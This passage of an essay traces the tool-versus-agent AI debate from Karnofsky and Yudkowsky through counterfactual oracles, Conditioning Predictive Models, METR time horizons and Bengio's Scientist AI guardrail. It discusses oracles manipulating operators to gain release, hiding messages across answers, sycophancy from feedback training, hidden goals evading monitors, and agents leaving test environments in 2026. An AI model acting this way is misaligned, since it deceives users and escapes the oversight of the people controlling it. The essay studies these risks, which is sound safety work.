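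He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much work searching for plans can involve. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improved on results like that would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much harder than scoring a list of routes. Explaining a plan might be no easier than finding it. The full explanation for why a chess program moved a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

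Karnofsky replied in the comments that programmers had repeatedly found ways to make complicated software understandable to its users. Yudkowsky doubted that Google Maps was a good guide to much more complex systems. He pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and was much harder to interpret. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways to see why it made each recommendation, but neither man had evidence about that.

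Yudkowsky was right that displaying a plan does not remove the hard parts of making one. This undermines Karnofsky's suggestion that tools would make the institute's work pointless, since its researchers would face many of the same problems in building a tool. But Karnofsky's main claim was that tools would be safer than agents, and the difficulty of building both doesn't show that they are equally dangerous. An agent needs the same understanding, prediction and search as a tool, but it also acts on the result without a person first deciding whether it should.

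Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the obvious path to advanced AI. Neither John McCarthy nor Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, had settled on them, and the leading textbook discussed the risks of AI without proposing them. He added that a lot of software acts without waiting for a user's approval. A computer reallocates its memory, a car applies stability control, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People tend to overlook such programs because they mostly notice software that displays something to them.

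These examples are good evidence against Karnofsky's generalisation about software, but weaker evidence about advanced AI, because a car's engineers choose in advance what stability control may do and can test it thousands of times. The opinions of well-known researchers are a good defence of the institute, which could hardly discuss every proposal, but they don't show whether Karnofsky's would work.

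The most serious part of the reply concerned plans that people carry out themselves. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Viliam_Bur, a LessWrong user who took part in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system, which has been given no power to act, replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The suicide gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

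Whether a tool would produce such an answer depends on what it scores. Suppose a factory owner asks how to raise output. Plan A would add 50 units a day, but the owner has only a 30% chance of accepting it. Plan B would add 40 units and has a nasty side effect, but the owner has a 90% chance of accepting it if the system describes it flatteringly and leaves out the side effect. A system that scores plans by what they would achieve if carried out chooses A, because 50 is more than 40. A system that scores its messages by the output it expects after the owner reads them chooses B, because B's expected gain is 0.9 × 40 = 36 units a day and A's is 0.3 × 50 = 15.

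Karnofsky's definition describes a system that scores plans, so the system has no built-in reason to flatter anyone. In the patient's case, the system scores messages. Commenters under Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) debated this distinction, and one of them noted that if the score ignores how people will respond, it is harder to specify what makes a plan good, because a plan's value usually depends on its consequences.

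Armstrong thought the safety problem would return when the tool had to summarise its plans. A superintelligence's plan to cure all diseases might consist of funding one laboratory, emailing a particular politician and typing a long series of commands, so people would have to rely on a summary to know what it would do. Somebody would have to define a good summary. If the test were whether people in the future agreed that the summary was good, a plan that forcibly changed their minds could pass. People couldn't train the system by choosing between summaries either, because they wouldn't know what the underlying plans involved. Armstrong believed the rule for good summaries would have to provide nearly all the safety that safe goals provide in an agent.

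He also considered what happens when people can stop halfway through a plan. This rules out openly murderous plans, which would fail because people would abandon them after the first deaths. But it favours plans that people would not want to stop until it was too late. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he added that the most powerful resource the tool's owners have is the AI itself, so the best plan may well be one that the AI carries out.

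Armstrong concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than an agent. His argument assumes that the AI is superintelligent and that people cannot follow its reasoning. One commenter replied that Karnofsky probably had in mind a weaker system whose workings people could inspect. Another pointed out that most of the better machine-learning methods were already fairly opaque. On the evidence of 2012, Armstrong's objection was strong against a superintelligent tool but much weaker against one whose plans people could check. Researchers in AI control later accepted a similar limit.

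### Gwern's argument that agents will win

Karnofsky had acknowledged that developers might race to build agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) argued that developers would do so even if they had no desire for power, because agents would be better products. He wrote that people want the money from trading shares rather than good advice about which share to buy in the next few microseconds.

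Part of Gwern's case rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only one part of it improves. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. In his example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, so better software can at most double the speed. The pressure to remove that person grows as the AI improves. Once the person takes 95% of the time, a faster AI can speed up the process by only about 5%, whereas removing the person would make it 20 times as fast.

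A person who slows the process down might still be useful for catching errors, but Gwern doubted that this would last. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, people mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

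He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think can learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever people give it. In what he called a trivial proof, he reasoned that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always display its answer, as a tool would, instead of acting. He noted that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

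The economic argument is the more convincing of the two. It applies wherever speed is valuable and people can tolerate occasional errors, although Gwern accepted that law and the fear of disasters might slow the shift to agents. Gwern's argument about intelligence depends on a very broad idea of action, which includes a neural network's choices of which parts of an image to focus on and how much computation to do. A tool could make both choices and still only display its result, so their usefulness does not show that anyone has to let an AI send emails or spend money. A tool would fall behind, however, on tasks that require choosing real experiments. The trivial proof also shows only that agents will be no worse than tools at the task, not how large their advantage is or whether it is worth the risk.

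Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, used the same competitive pressure to argue for stopping at oracles. He assumed people could build a safe oracle. He argued that someone will always be able to build a more powerful but less safe system than any safe design, so society will have to agree on a limit at some point. A rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen is easier for outside auditors to check than a rule limiting an agent's impact. He also thought a rogue employee could more easily remove a cautious agent's restraints than turn an oracle into an agent.

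One reply was that keeping a person technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. A manager who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without reading them follows the rule about pixels but provides almost no protection. In 2022 Byrnes added a note saying that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

Karnofsky had once suspected that AI experts had good reasons to be untroubled by the risks, and the difference between tools and agents had seemed a strong candidate. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he too had changed his mind as he came to know the field better. He had become more worried about advanced AI, but this did not refute his definitions of tools and agents.

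### Oracles and self-fulfilling answers

While Karnofsky's critics argued over tools, other researchers studied how to make oracles safe. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Nick Bostrom with the name. The main early study, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, reviewed ways to control an oracle. It covered physical isolation, the risk that the oracle would manipulate the people who questioned it, and which questions might be safe to ask. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

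Karnofsky complained that the paper assumed an oracle would be an agent in a box. The description was fair, but one of the problems with oracles requires very little agency. A forecast can change the event it describes, so a system that selects its answers for accuracy may choose answers that come true because it gave them.

Suppose a central bank asks an oracle whether a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money next week, and publishes the answer. If the oracle predicts a run, the prediction frightens customers and a run follows 95% of the time. If it predicts calm, the week is calm 90% of the time. An oracle that scores a point for every correct answer does best by predicting a run, because that answer is more likely to be correct. Its record would look excellent, even though a run is 95% likely when it predicts one and only 10% likely when it predicts calm.

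The oracle would behave this way even if it had no dislike of banks and no desire to escape. Perfect boxing wouldn't change this, nor would making every answer honest in the sense of matching what happened. Training it only to be more accurate would make matters worse, because it would get better at identifying announcements that come true once people hear them.

### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

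Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle has answered, a random process occasionally triggers an erasure. People then never see the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read what it wrote. The reward is

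R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S(F, o) is the score for accuracy. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. Since only erased answers can earn anything, the expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E],

which is the chance of an erasure multiplied by the average score in the erased cases. The oracle cannot affect P(E), so it does best by giving whatever answer would score highest if nobody read it.

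In the bank example, suppose there is a run 15% of the time when nobody hears a forecast. Each answer then has the following chance of turning out to be right.

| | Oracle answers "run" | Oracle answers "calm" |
|---|---|---|
| People read the answer | 95% | 90% |
| Nobody reads the answer | 15% | 85% |

The ordinary oracle uses the first row and predicts a run, while the counterfactual oracle uses the second row and predicts calm. When the central bank publishes the prediction of calm, the chance of a run falls to 10%.

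The method also works when the answer is a number. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score for reporting the true expected value. One such rule is −(F − o)². Let F be 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and let q be the chance of a run when the answer goes unread. The expected score in the erased cases is

−(o − q)² − q(1 − q).

The oracle's answer does not affect the last term, so the best answer is o = q, or 15%. In general, the counterfactual oracle reports E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody ever reads its answer.

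The design is also meant to prevent deliberate manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, pessimistically, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Under their scheme, a persuasive answer that people read earns no reward, because the oracle's episode has already ended, and an answer that nobody reads cannot persuade anyone.

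An experiment tested the scoring rule on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. When people did see it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted, because the forecast influenced investors and customers. The network's error fell to zero in the unread cases but not in the read ones. For example, if a company would make 6 when nobody saw the forecast, the network learned to predict 6, but when people saw that prediction, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

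An oracle scored on published forecasts could have removed that error by predicting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy so that it will not choose the future it predicts. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic works in a very simple case. Because the network had no way to manipulate anyone, the experiment provides no evidence about how a far more capable system would behave.

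This safety measure limits how the oracle can be trained and used. The system learns only from erased answers, so erasing one answer in 100 gives it one training example for every 100 questions. Its developers also need an outcome that an automatic system can measure on its own. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, for instance, they must be prepared to test the treatment whenever the answer is erased, without knowing what the oracle predicted. They cannot put the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the original oracle would then do best by predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence they were trying to remove.

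The forecast may also be wrong about the world in which people read it. This matters if the central bank wants to know how customers will react to the announcement, but not much if it is deciding whether to intervene, because then it needs to know the risk of a run without any announcement.

The argument also assumes that the automatic scoring cannot be manipulated and that the oracle optimizes only for its reward within the current episode. The formula cannot guarantee either assumption. A system might learn some other goal in training and give harmful answers to pursue it, even though the reward does not encourage such answers.

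Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle for questions that do not suit erasure. It can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators believe are safe. It can handle some questions whose answers are hard to score automatically. For example, people could ask which research project to fund, fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. But people read its answers, so it can still make a forecast come true. It must also optimize only the score for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking replies, as a boxed AI could over a long series of yes-or-no answers.

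Splitting a question between two oracles doesn't necessarily help. Suppose operators trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 possibilities, but need to choose among 1,024, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they cannot check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The restriction therefore works best for questions that people can break into parts and check one at a time.

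The counterfactual oracle resolves the objection about self-fulfilling forecasts for systems that meet its assumptions. Those systems are much narrower than the general adviser Karnofsky imagined, which was supposed to propose plans as well as predict events.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, defended something closer to that general adviser in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a rational agent that pursues a goal. People had developed that picture as an idealised model of human decision-makers, and he thought it a poor description of what AI developers were building. He started instead from how developers produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform.

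On Drexler's account, developers would build more and more services that each perform a task. A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and a third to design trials, while its staff decided which drugs to pursue. Eventually the services could cover nearly every task people want done, including developing new services. He called this comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could reach a superintelligent level without any single system that understood everything and pursued its own long-term goal.

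*Reframing Superintelligence* gave a fuller reply to the argument about self-improvement than Karnofsky's fixed number of rounds. AI research consists of tasks such as writing code, designing networks and running tests. AI services could automate these one by one, which would speed up the development of better services. Improvement would happen across many separate systems and the people who use them, rather than inside one program that rewrites itself.

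Drexler also dropped Karnofsky's strict rule that a tool only displays its results. Some services could act, and a company could buy an agent like any other product. This makes his position less vulnerable to Gwern's argument, because a delivery robot can have all the advantages of acting while its job stays limited to delivering parcels. But the bottleneck reappears wherever people have to coordinate the services. If the drug company's staff take weeks to compare results that the services produce in minutes, a rival has a strong incentive to let an agent run the whole process.

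Having safe services available also does not prevent anyone from building a dangerous agent. A service that can develop any new system on request could help develop such an agent. A later forum post, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes Drexler as saying that he assumes concerns about agents are important and does not dispute them. He claimed that agents are not necessary for highly capable AI, which is a more modest claim than that nobody will build them.

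Soares objected that narrow services must either lack what makes intelligence powerful or contain it somewhere. His objection concerns whether AI can stay divided into such services. In 2019 most commercial AI systems still did one kind of job each, as in Drexler's picture. A language model fits that picture less easily, because a single network can translate, write code and give medical advice.

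## Language models as tools and oracles, and their use as agents

The developers of the first large language models trained networks to continue text, and found that a network that did this well enough could also answer questions, though they had not set out to build an oracle. When chatbots based on these networks became popular in late 2022, nearly all they did was answer questions, which is close to the definition of oracle AI. Within three years, the same companies were investing heavily in agents built on the same kind of network.

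### What predicting text rewards

Before training, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a document, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so the score for a whole document is

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

where p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability of the third token given the two before it. Training adjusts the weights to raise this total over an enormous number of documents.

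Like the rule that Armstrong and O'Rorke chose for their oracle, this one gives the best average score to honest probabilities. But the probabilities concern what people write, which may not be true. Suppose a sentence about the capital of Australia ends with "Canberra" in 80% of documents and with "Sydney" in the rest. A network that gives these words probabilities of 80% and 20% scores −0.50 on average (using natural logarithms), while one that gives them 99% and 1% is closer to the truth but scores lower, at −0.93.

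Telling the network to be truthful does not solve this. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that people who are told to make only true statements sometimes lie or make mistakes, so a network that predicts human text well will reproduce those lies and mistakes. They also note that a prompt tends to make the network imitate a particular kind of writer, who may have their own goals and may not be benevolent.

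A language model is trained to predict documents that already exist, so it can't improve its score by flattering a reader or making the world easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rorke had to erase their oracle's answers to remove that incentive. Because a model trained only on text has no such incentive, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues do not count it as goal-directed, although they warn that suitable software could still use it to pursue a goal.

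### What later training changes

A model trained only in this way works poorly as an oracle. If the text so far is a question about treating gout, the most likely continuation may be another question, because such questions often appear in exams. Developers therefore train the model further on sample conversations in which questions receive helpful answers. It still predicts text, but now it mostly predicts what a helpful assistant would write.

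Training on human feedback is a bigger change. Suppose a user asks about a business plan that will probably fail, and 60% of raters prefer praise to a warning. Training will then favour praise. The model now earns reward through its effect on a person, whereas before this training nothing a reader did could affect its score. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, treat such flattery as an existing example of misalignment. They suspect that imitating people already gives models some human drives, such as self-preservation, and that rewarding models for winning approval makes the problem worse.

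According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, developers also give models mathematical puzzles or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the series of actions that leads to a solution. Developers have trained the network to please people and complete tasks, even though the chat window may look the same.

### Conditioning a predictor

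In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues asked how people could safely get useful work out of a network that did nothing but predict. They compared the collection of training data to a camera, which turns whatever is in front of it into pictures, just as gathering documents from the internet turns events in the world into text. To predict the text well, a network needs some model of the world that produced it.

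A prompt then works like evidence about that world. If tomorrow's news reports that someone dug up treasure in Toronto, a good predictor will infer that the treasure was probably there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues proposed using prompts whose most likely continuation is valuable human work. Their main example was AI safety research.

In a simple test, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that no single solution existed. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model announced a full solution and began to describe one. The second prompt made a serious attempt more likely, or at least made the text look more like one, but a prompt cannot guarantee that the contents are true.

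The failure they feared most arises when the requested work is too good for people to have produced. An exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had most likely been played by a computer. If a user asks for a brilliant solution to alignment, the predictor may similarly infer that an AI wrote it, and that AI may be misaligned. The predictor would then produce the text it predicts such an AI would write, including text meant to manipulate the reader.

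Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the prompt describes a convincing solution to alignment that appears next year. The predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will produce one by then. It also assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned superintelligence will exist, and a 1 in 2 chance that such an AI would publish a convincing fake. The predictor's odds are then five to one that the solution came from the AI rather than from people (0.0005 against 0.0001). The possibility of an AI author would hardly matter for an ordinary research paper, because people write those every day.

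The predictor can imitate a malign superintelligence if its model of the world includes the possibility of such an AI and some idea of how it might behave. It does not need to be superintelligent itself or to have examples of such an AI's writing. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher whose advice nobody should trust because they are doing their best to imitate a malign AI.

They concluded that, unless somebody found a remedy, "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". A predictor of the future will mostly imitate people if misaligned AI is unlikely to appear, but it may imitate a misaligned AI if one is likely, which is when people most need help.

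One possible remedy was to ask only for proofs that a computer can check, but they thought this would rarely help because almost nothing people want from a powerful AI comes in that form. Another was to describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely. For example, the prompt might include reports that a nuclear war has set civilisation back but that enough safety researchers have survived to keep working. If this gave the researchers a 1 in 100 chance of success and cut the chance of a misaligned superintelligence to 1 in 10,000, such an AI would account for only about 0.5% of the predicted solutions. But no prompt can rule out a superintelligence that already exists and is hiding, so some risk would remain.

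This argument applies only to systems that treat a prompt as evidence about the world. Hubinger and colleagues list several other accounts of how a language model might work, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to an agent that is pretending to predict. They thought many models given further training might still be predictors, but were less sure about those trained on human feedback. Their evidence that a model may attribute text to an AI was weak. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", but OpenAI had trained that version to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards presenting itself as an AI.

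Even so, the objection identifies a danger in systems with no desires. Karnofsky expected a tool to be safe because it would have none, but a predictor without desires may still produce the advice that an agent with desires would give.

### Scoring the predictions of 2012

In the 2023 forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, participants compared the claims of Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern with what had happened since. One participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was turning out to be the better one. The three had made claims about several different questions, and none of them was right about all of them.

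Karnofsky predicted better than his critics which kind of general system would come first. Game-playing programs and other narrow agents were already common, but the first systems that could help with almost any written task mostly displayed text and left the user to act. In this respect, his "default picture" forecast the first few years of general-purpose AI well.

Karnofsky was less accurate about how such a system would work. He imagined a program that scored possible actions and displayed the results in a form people could understand. A language model instead produces its answer token by token from billions of weights, and the explanation it gives may not be the real reason for the answer. Yudkowsky had warned that explaining a choice could be as hard as making it. Language models are evidence for both this warning and his claim that a general tool would be hard to build, since Karnofsky's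 few-line sketch left out nearly all the work of building one.

Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate working out an action from carrying it out, which he saw as an easy way to turn an agent into a tool. But developers can also turn a tool into an agent by adding software that executes the commands a model displays. This weakens Byrnes's claim that turning an oracle into an agent would be harder than unleashing a cautious agent, although making the resulting agents reliable took a lot of further training.

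The pessimists were less accurate than they expected about whether AI would understand plain instructions. Several years after the original dispute, Soares used the example of a magical helper that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room because its goal leaves out everything else people care about. A participant in the 2023 discussion argued that a robot controlled by a language model would just fill the cauldron, and would stop if asked. If the difficulty were as basic as the story suggested, GPT-4 should have made many foolish mistakes by taking requests too literally, but it mostly did not.

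Another participant credited this to imitation. A model that has learned how people use language will not interpret a request to fill a cauldron as a request to make absolutely certain that it is full. This largely removes one of the four parts of Karnofsky's program that Yudkowsky had called magical, understanding what the user wants.

But a model can understand an instruction without being committed to it. The participant who raised the cauldron example accepted that deception and power-seeking remained valid concerns. Another wrote that good sense in today's models would not matter if somebody trained a desperate planner with one simple desire. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 support this distinction. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which does not suggest that they had misunderstood plain English.

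Gwern's argument held up best in the market. By 2025, according to TIME, OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in systems that could make plans and carry them out, aiming to create virtual employees. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

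METR has measured how much more these agents can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out the model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
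| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the time horizon grew at least 274-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months.

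METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure shows little except that the model has reached the end of the scale. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR also reported a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would leave GPT-5 at 171 minutes, still about 49 times the figure for GPT-4, so the correction is much too small to explain the growth.

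A 16-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, not that it can replace a person for two working days. If a project consisted of two such tasks and the failures were independent, the agent would finish both only 25% of the time. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI gave its agents. Gwern correctly predicted the pressure to remove people from the process, but they were still involved in demanding work.

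### Where language models revive the old idea

Ordinary language models resemble tools and oracles but do not revive either proposal. Their developers wanted capable general-purpose products and changed the training as soon as another method made the models more useful. A chatbot's success shows that a machine can be very useful while only answering questions. It provides little evidence about whether an oracle would be safe, especially once developers have trained the chatbot on approval and task success.

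*Conditioning Predictive Models* revives oracle AI by proposing to limit an AI to prediction to keep it safe. Hubinger and colleagues replaced the oracle, which answers as accurately as it can, with a predictor of what trustworthy people would write. They also aimed only for human-level and slightly superhuman work, which mostly avoids the old objections about superintelligence, much as AI control does.

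Agents built from language models show that an oracle can be turned into an agent when nobody has a strong reason to keep it an oracle. They neither revive the idea of oracle AI nor closely resemble it.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, deliberately returned to the oracle idea. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that year that the design was similar to earlier oracles. The main change is in how the system would acquire its abilities. Earlier researchers mostly tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Bengio wants to train a system that never develops preferences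 about the world.

The 2025 design has two parts. The world model proposes theories of what causes what, and gives each a weight according to how short it is and how well it explains the data:

weight ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(data | theory)

Here L is the length of the theory in bits, so each extra bit halves its starting weight. The inference machine then answers questions. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, it estimates the probability of Y by averaging over the theories:

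P(Y | X) = Σ weight × P(Y | X, theory)

with weights that add up to 1. In practice there are far too many theories to list, so the inference machine would be a neural network trained to approximate the average.

The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. Two theories of the pipework explain the records equally well. On the shorter theory, opening the valve has a 0.1% chance of injuring somebody. On the other, which is three bits longer, the chance is 60%. The shorter theory gets eight times the weight, so the average risk is

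8/9 × 0.1% + 1/9 × 60% ≈ 6.8%.

A system that relied only on the better theory would report 0.1%. If the plant's limit were 1%, that system would let the agent open the valve, but Scientist AI would stop the agent.

Scientist AI also treats text differently from how a language model does. If somebody writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the training data would record that this person made the claim, and the system would separately estimate the probability that the claim is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that only direct measurements, the results of running computer code and proven mathematics would count as facts from the start. The system could then learn from human writing without learning to write like a person.

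This partly addresses the failure that worried Hubinger and colleagues. A user would ask Scientist AI whether a proposed alignment method works, rather than for the report that somebody would write about it. If a misaligned AI might have written the proposal, the system would treat that as one possible explanation of the text and would have no reason to imitate the author. The approach depends on separating claims from facts across a vast collection of documents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues have specified the requirements for doing this but have not produced a finished procedure.

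In the 2026 version, Bengio and his team call the trained network the Predictor. Another component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help with a hard question, such as the steps of a mathematical proof. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. People could inspect these statements to see how the system reached its answer.

### A guardrail for agents

Bengio expects other developers to keep building agents, so he also wants to use Scientist AI to check those agents' actions. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance of specified kinds of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Bengio and colleagues planned to build an early version by giving an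 existing frontier model further training. This version would provide weaker assurances than a system trained from scratch.

The same check would apply to the system's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the system withholds it.

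The comparison is between releasing the answer and saying nothing. If p is the chance of harm after release and p₀ the chance without it, the system withholds the answer when

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α,

where α is a limit that people set beforehand. In the toxin example, if the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would make the odds of harm about 42 times higher. An answer that made no difference would pass even if the world were already dangerous.

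This version of AI control uses a monitor designed to have no stake in the outcome, instead of one that people merely hope is trustworthy. It still has the other limits of monitoring. Bengio told reporters that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, and even an honest guardrail could miss a danger it could not infer from its data.

### The objection that goals could still emerge

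LawZero's design tries to remove any incentive for the Predictor to influence events. The Predictor would be trained on a fixed dataset, and nobody would reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its answers. Bengio and his co-authors call this consequence invariance. The Predictor would also keep no memory between questions, which would make long-term plans harder to pursue. These measures address self-fulfilling forecasts during training. If releasing any of several forecasts could make it come true, separate, openly specified rules would decide which to release.

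A system can still acquire goals that its training did not reward. Bengio and colleagues responded to this concern in 2025 by arguing that a theory containing hidden instructions would need extra bits to describe them. Ten extra bits would cut the theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024 (2¹⁰), and the theory would probably also predict the data less well. This is a good argument about theories that the system writes down, but it is weaker against a goal that arises in the neural network itself, which only approximates the calculation and whose weights nobody can read as a theory.

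The 2026 argument addresses the network more directly. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with its guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. Imagine grouping all possible Predictors by their training score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts, and C the most that training could multiply that share. They prove that, under their assumptions,

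chance of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the upper limit would be 100%, so the result would give no guarantee.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate risk repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If a dangerous plan needed 30 false reassurances, and a faulty Predictor gave each one independently 10% of the time, the chance of all 30 would be 10⁻³⁰. But a hidden goal could produce all 30 at once, so the errors would not be independent. The argument also depends on C being small, meaning that training must not favour such a goal by accident. Consequence invariance makes this more plausible because training never rewards the harm itself, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

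Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that part of the network might pursue a goal while giving coherent explanations, and that the Explainer could not reveal beliefs that cannot be put into words. They expect such a network either to show signs of its goal or to make errors that lower its training score. The proof does not cover human misuse, honest mistakes, attacks through carefully written questions or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor. In its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero likewise presented the result as a formal case based on assumptions and proposed experiments to test them.

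Scientist AI has been developed much more in theory than in experiments. In one study listed on LawZero's research page, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of existing language models while the models processed one sentence in a text, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances in training, so the researchers discussed whether a model could tell that it was being trained. That possibility matters for any safety test, but the study does not show whether Scientist AI works. LawZero has not described a test of a complete Scientist AI, and in 2025 its researchers noted that the methods they hoped to use had worked only on short theories in narrow fields.

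### Whether anyone would use it

Gwern's objection applies to Scientist AI as much as to earlier tools, because many customers want a system that completes tasks for them. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that most leading laboratories still prefer agents for the prospect of immediate profits and lower costs. LawZero argues that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in its design. Even if that is true of the Predictor, the argument only compares one predictor with another, so it does not show that a predictor can compete with an agent.

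The guardrail is a better reply, because a company could keep its agent and add a check. If an agent took ten seconds over each action, a guardrail that took two seconds would make the work take 20% longer, while a person who took five minutes to approve each action would make it take 31 times as long as with no check. An automatic guardrail could avoid most of the delay that Gwern thought would drive people out of the process.

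Its cost is harder to avoid. A guardrail as capable as the best agents might need training on the same scale, and Bengio said LawZero hoped to demonstrate the method well enough to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for that. Until the full system is trained, nobody can know whether it would be as accurate as a language model of the same size. Companies might also settle for a cheaper monitor that catches most ordinary mistakes but gives less protection against a deceptive agent.

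Regulation could change companies' incentives. If the law required agents to pass an independent check, a company that paid for a strong guardrail would no longer lose customers to one that did not. Bengio does not expect a technical solution to be enough. In the interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, CBS News reported that he wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI.

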